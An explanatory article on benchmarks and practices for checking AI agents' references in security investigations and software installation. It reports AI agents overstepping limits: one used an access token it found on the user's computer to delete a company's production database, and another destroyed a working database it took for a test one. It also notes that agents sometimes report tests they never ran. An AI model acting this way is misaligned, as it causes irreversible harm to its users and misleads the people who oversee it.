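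*SIR-Bench* tests whether an agent looks beyond the alert that started the investigation. Researchers at Amazon Web Services replayed 129 patterns from real incidents in cloud accounts, with variations, to produce 794 cases. Their agent recognised 461 of 475 attacks (97.1%) and correctly dismissed 234 of 319 false alarms (73.4%). *SIR-Bench* puts experienced human analysts at roughly 85–90% for attacks and 70–80% for false alarms, but those ranges come from operational records, not the same cases.

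The agent did less well at finding new evidence. The paper reports that the agent found 41.9% of the facts that an investigation should add to the alert. This overall figure is probably too high, because it equals the result for the best of the four attack types, and the other three range from 18.0% to 35.7%. Weighting the four results by the number of attacks of each type gives about 34%.

For attacks that ran malicious files, the agent found only 18.0% of the expected new facts, because its logs recorded activity in the cloud account but not what programs did inside each computer. Such an agent can name the right log, query it correctly, and still get an empty result that gives no information about the malware.

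This score measures how many of the expected facts appear in the agent's report. It deducts nothing for additional claims, so a report with every expected fact and ten invented ones would score 100%.

Anand and colleagues tested five models on 51 scenarios from Linux and Windows logs, 25 they had staged themselves and 26 from a public collection. The models had to sort attacks from false alarms and find three kinds of activity, including lateral movement (an attacker's spread from one computer to another). In the public data, every model recognised all five attacks in the sorting task, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 blocks of harmless log lines, while GPT-5 flagged 12. Lateral movement was harder to find, and the best model found 7 of 19 instances.

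Real names caused many of the false alarms. The researchers examined 19 that at least four of the five models had raised, and in 18 the models' explanations relied heavily on names. One was a scheduled task called `clear_logs`, which ran a file named `DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat`. Both names were in the logs, so checking that they existed would not have exposed the mistake. ChatGPT made a similar error in 2023, when it treated the comment "hacker" on a login key as a sign of an attack.

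This study comes closest to measuring invented details, because another model scored the explanations from one to five and deducted points for contradictions and irrelevant facts. The average scores for the four tasks ranged from 3.79 to 4.64, but they cover only attacks that the models had correctly identified, and the paper gives no count of invented details.

A second model may be more useful for reading logs than for confirming a tool name. Of the distinct false alarms, 350 came from only one or two models each, and only 19 came from four or more. The models in Churilov's package survey shared a much larger proportion of their errors, perhaps because they were recalling names from similar training data, while the models reading logs could see the evidence. But requiring agreement would also discard real attacks that only one model noticed.

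A correct conclusion doesn't show that a model read the evidence properly. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to judge from 216 log excerpts how far each attack had progressed. The models could choose preparation, execution, result or insufficient evidence, and the four answers were balanced, so guessing would score about 25%. The best model scored 44.4%. Some correct answers came with flawed reasoning.

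The newer successors to the models in these tests would probably score higher. Most of the tests used saved logs and images, so they measured analysis but not the risk of a wrong command on a running computer.

### Software installation and shell commands

Name checks work better for package installation than for incident response. Public registries list the packages for most popular languages, a lookup takes seconds, and an invented name usually produces an error.

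In the programming language Go, a package's name is normally the web address of its code. In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked five sizes of the open model Qwen for commands to install Go packages, and counted a package as invented if its address didn't respond. On questions drawn from Stack Overflow, the smallest model invented 40.6% of its packages and one with seven billion parameters invented 34.0%. Commercial models had far lower rates in the surveys of Python and JavaScript.

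The check can be wrong in both directions. An address may fail because the owner has deleted a real package, and an address that responds may not contain a Go package. A trial installation would show whether a responding address contains one.

Haque and colleagues mainly studied the effects of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. This matters to forensic laboratories that run models on their own computers to keep case data private. With 8-bit numbers, the smallest model's rate on the Stack Overflow questions rose from 40.6% to 43.0%. With 4-bit numbers, its rate on another set of programming tasks rose from 53.6% to 98.8%.

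On the Stack Overflow questions, the seven-billion-parameter model's rate fell instead, from 34.0% to 10.2% with 4-bit numbers. That could be a real improvement, or the compressed model may have repeated a few well-known packages whether or not they suited the task. The rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Either way, a laboratory needs to test the exact compressed version it uses, because the original model's results may be very different.

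A real package can also be unsafe. Of the real packages that the smallest model recommended for the Stack Overflow questions, 12.5% had known security flaws. A name check would pass all of them, so it needs to be combined with a search of a vulnerability database. Testing a package on a disposable virtual machine protects the user's own computer but may not reveal malware that shows no obvious signs.

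Other shell commands have no registry of correct uses, but the manual shows whether a command and its options exist, and some commands offer a preview. In PowerShell, the command line that comes with Windows, adding `-WhatIf` to `Remove-Item` lists what the command would delete without deleting anything. Unlike a name check, a preview can help the user catch a path that exists but leads to the wrong folder, as long as they read the list and recognise the file that shouldn't be on it.

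### A valid command on the wrong storage

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* identifies the agent as the coding program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate set of systems for testing changes.

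PocketOS rented its storage from Railway, a cloud provider. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's computer. A token works like a password for programs, and this one gave access to the whole account. The agent used it to send Railway the command `volumeDelete` with the identifier of a storage volume, and Railway's system carried out the command immediately.

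Every reference in that command resolved. Railway had a function called `volumeDelete`, the token was valid, and the identifier belonged to a real volume. To catch the mistake, somebody would have had to check what was on the volume. The first two conditions held, because the account listed its volumes and a lookup would have taken seconds. The other two didn't, because the agent could not test the deletion harmlessly and the command succeeded just as it would have on the right volume.

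TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent later said it had guessed instead of verifying. That is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. The founder, Jer Crane, put more of the blame on Railway's design, which let one command erase a volume and its backups without confirmation. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the backups appeared to be gone, but says Railway also kept copies elsewhere and recovered all the data. Each company has a reason to stress the other's part in the accident, but their accounts of the command agree.

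Railway's website already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, and the company's remedy was to extend this to commands that programs send. This protects customers even if nobody checks a name. When nobody can try a step safely, the best substitute is to make it reversible. Forensic examiners get the same protection by using a working copy of the evidence.

A second accident suggests that backups alone may not be enough. According to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame", 2026), Claude Opus 5 mistook a working database for a test one in July 2026 and destroyed it. The backups restored only part of the data.

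Incident responders face the same risk if they give an agent administrator rights on a network under attack. An account that can read logs but not delete them would prevent the worst mistakes, even if the agent gets a command wrong.

### Agents that check their own references

The case for dropping separate checks is that a capable agent no longer has to rely on memory. It can search a registry, read a program's manual, run the program and correct itself when it sees an error. If a path fails, it can search the whole disk for the file name. It can also check every reference this way, which no examiner has time to do.

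This argument holds for invented tool names and commands, because they usually fail when run. Jajodia and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 rarely gave up, and tried other approaches when one failed. But wrong commands were still one of the two main causes of failure for both models, even though the agents saw the error messages and could try again.

The other main cause was an earlier mistake. For example, an agent that failed to extract a malicious PDF from network traffic couldn't answer later questions about that PDF. A person with limited time should therefore check the references that later steps depend on, such as the version of Windows, before the conclusions.

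Self-checking also catches some errors much better than others. Suppose an agent considers 100 references, of which four are invented and four are real names with the wrong purpose, location or meaning. If its own tests catch 95% of the invented ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the total falls from eight errors to an average of 3.4, of which 3.2 are real names used wrongly. These percentages are made up, but the shift towards that kind of error is likely to be right, because a missing program produces an error message and nothing similar exposes a misread timestamp.

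An agent that misinterprets an artefact may also design a test that repeats the mistake. If it treats the Shimcache timestamp as the time a program last ran, it might copy a newly built program to a test computer, run it immediately, and find a timestamp from the same minute. The test would seem to confirm the interpretation, but the timestamp shows when the file was last modified. Running a program last modified months earlier would have exposed the error.

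A test can also cause the damage it is meant to prevent. The agent at PocketOS could have learned what `volumeDelete` does to that volume by running it, but running it is what caused the damage.

Agents that test their references can make separate checking much faster, but they don't remove the need for it. To find AnyDesk's log, an agent could install the program both ways on a virtual machine, make a connection each time and record where the log appears. An examiner could review that test in a few minutes, instead of spending 45 minutes on the test themselves, and could explain it in court. Ordinary software should write the record of the test, because agents sometimes report tests that they never ran.
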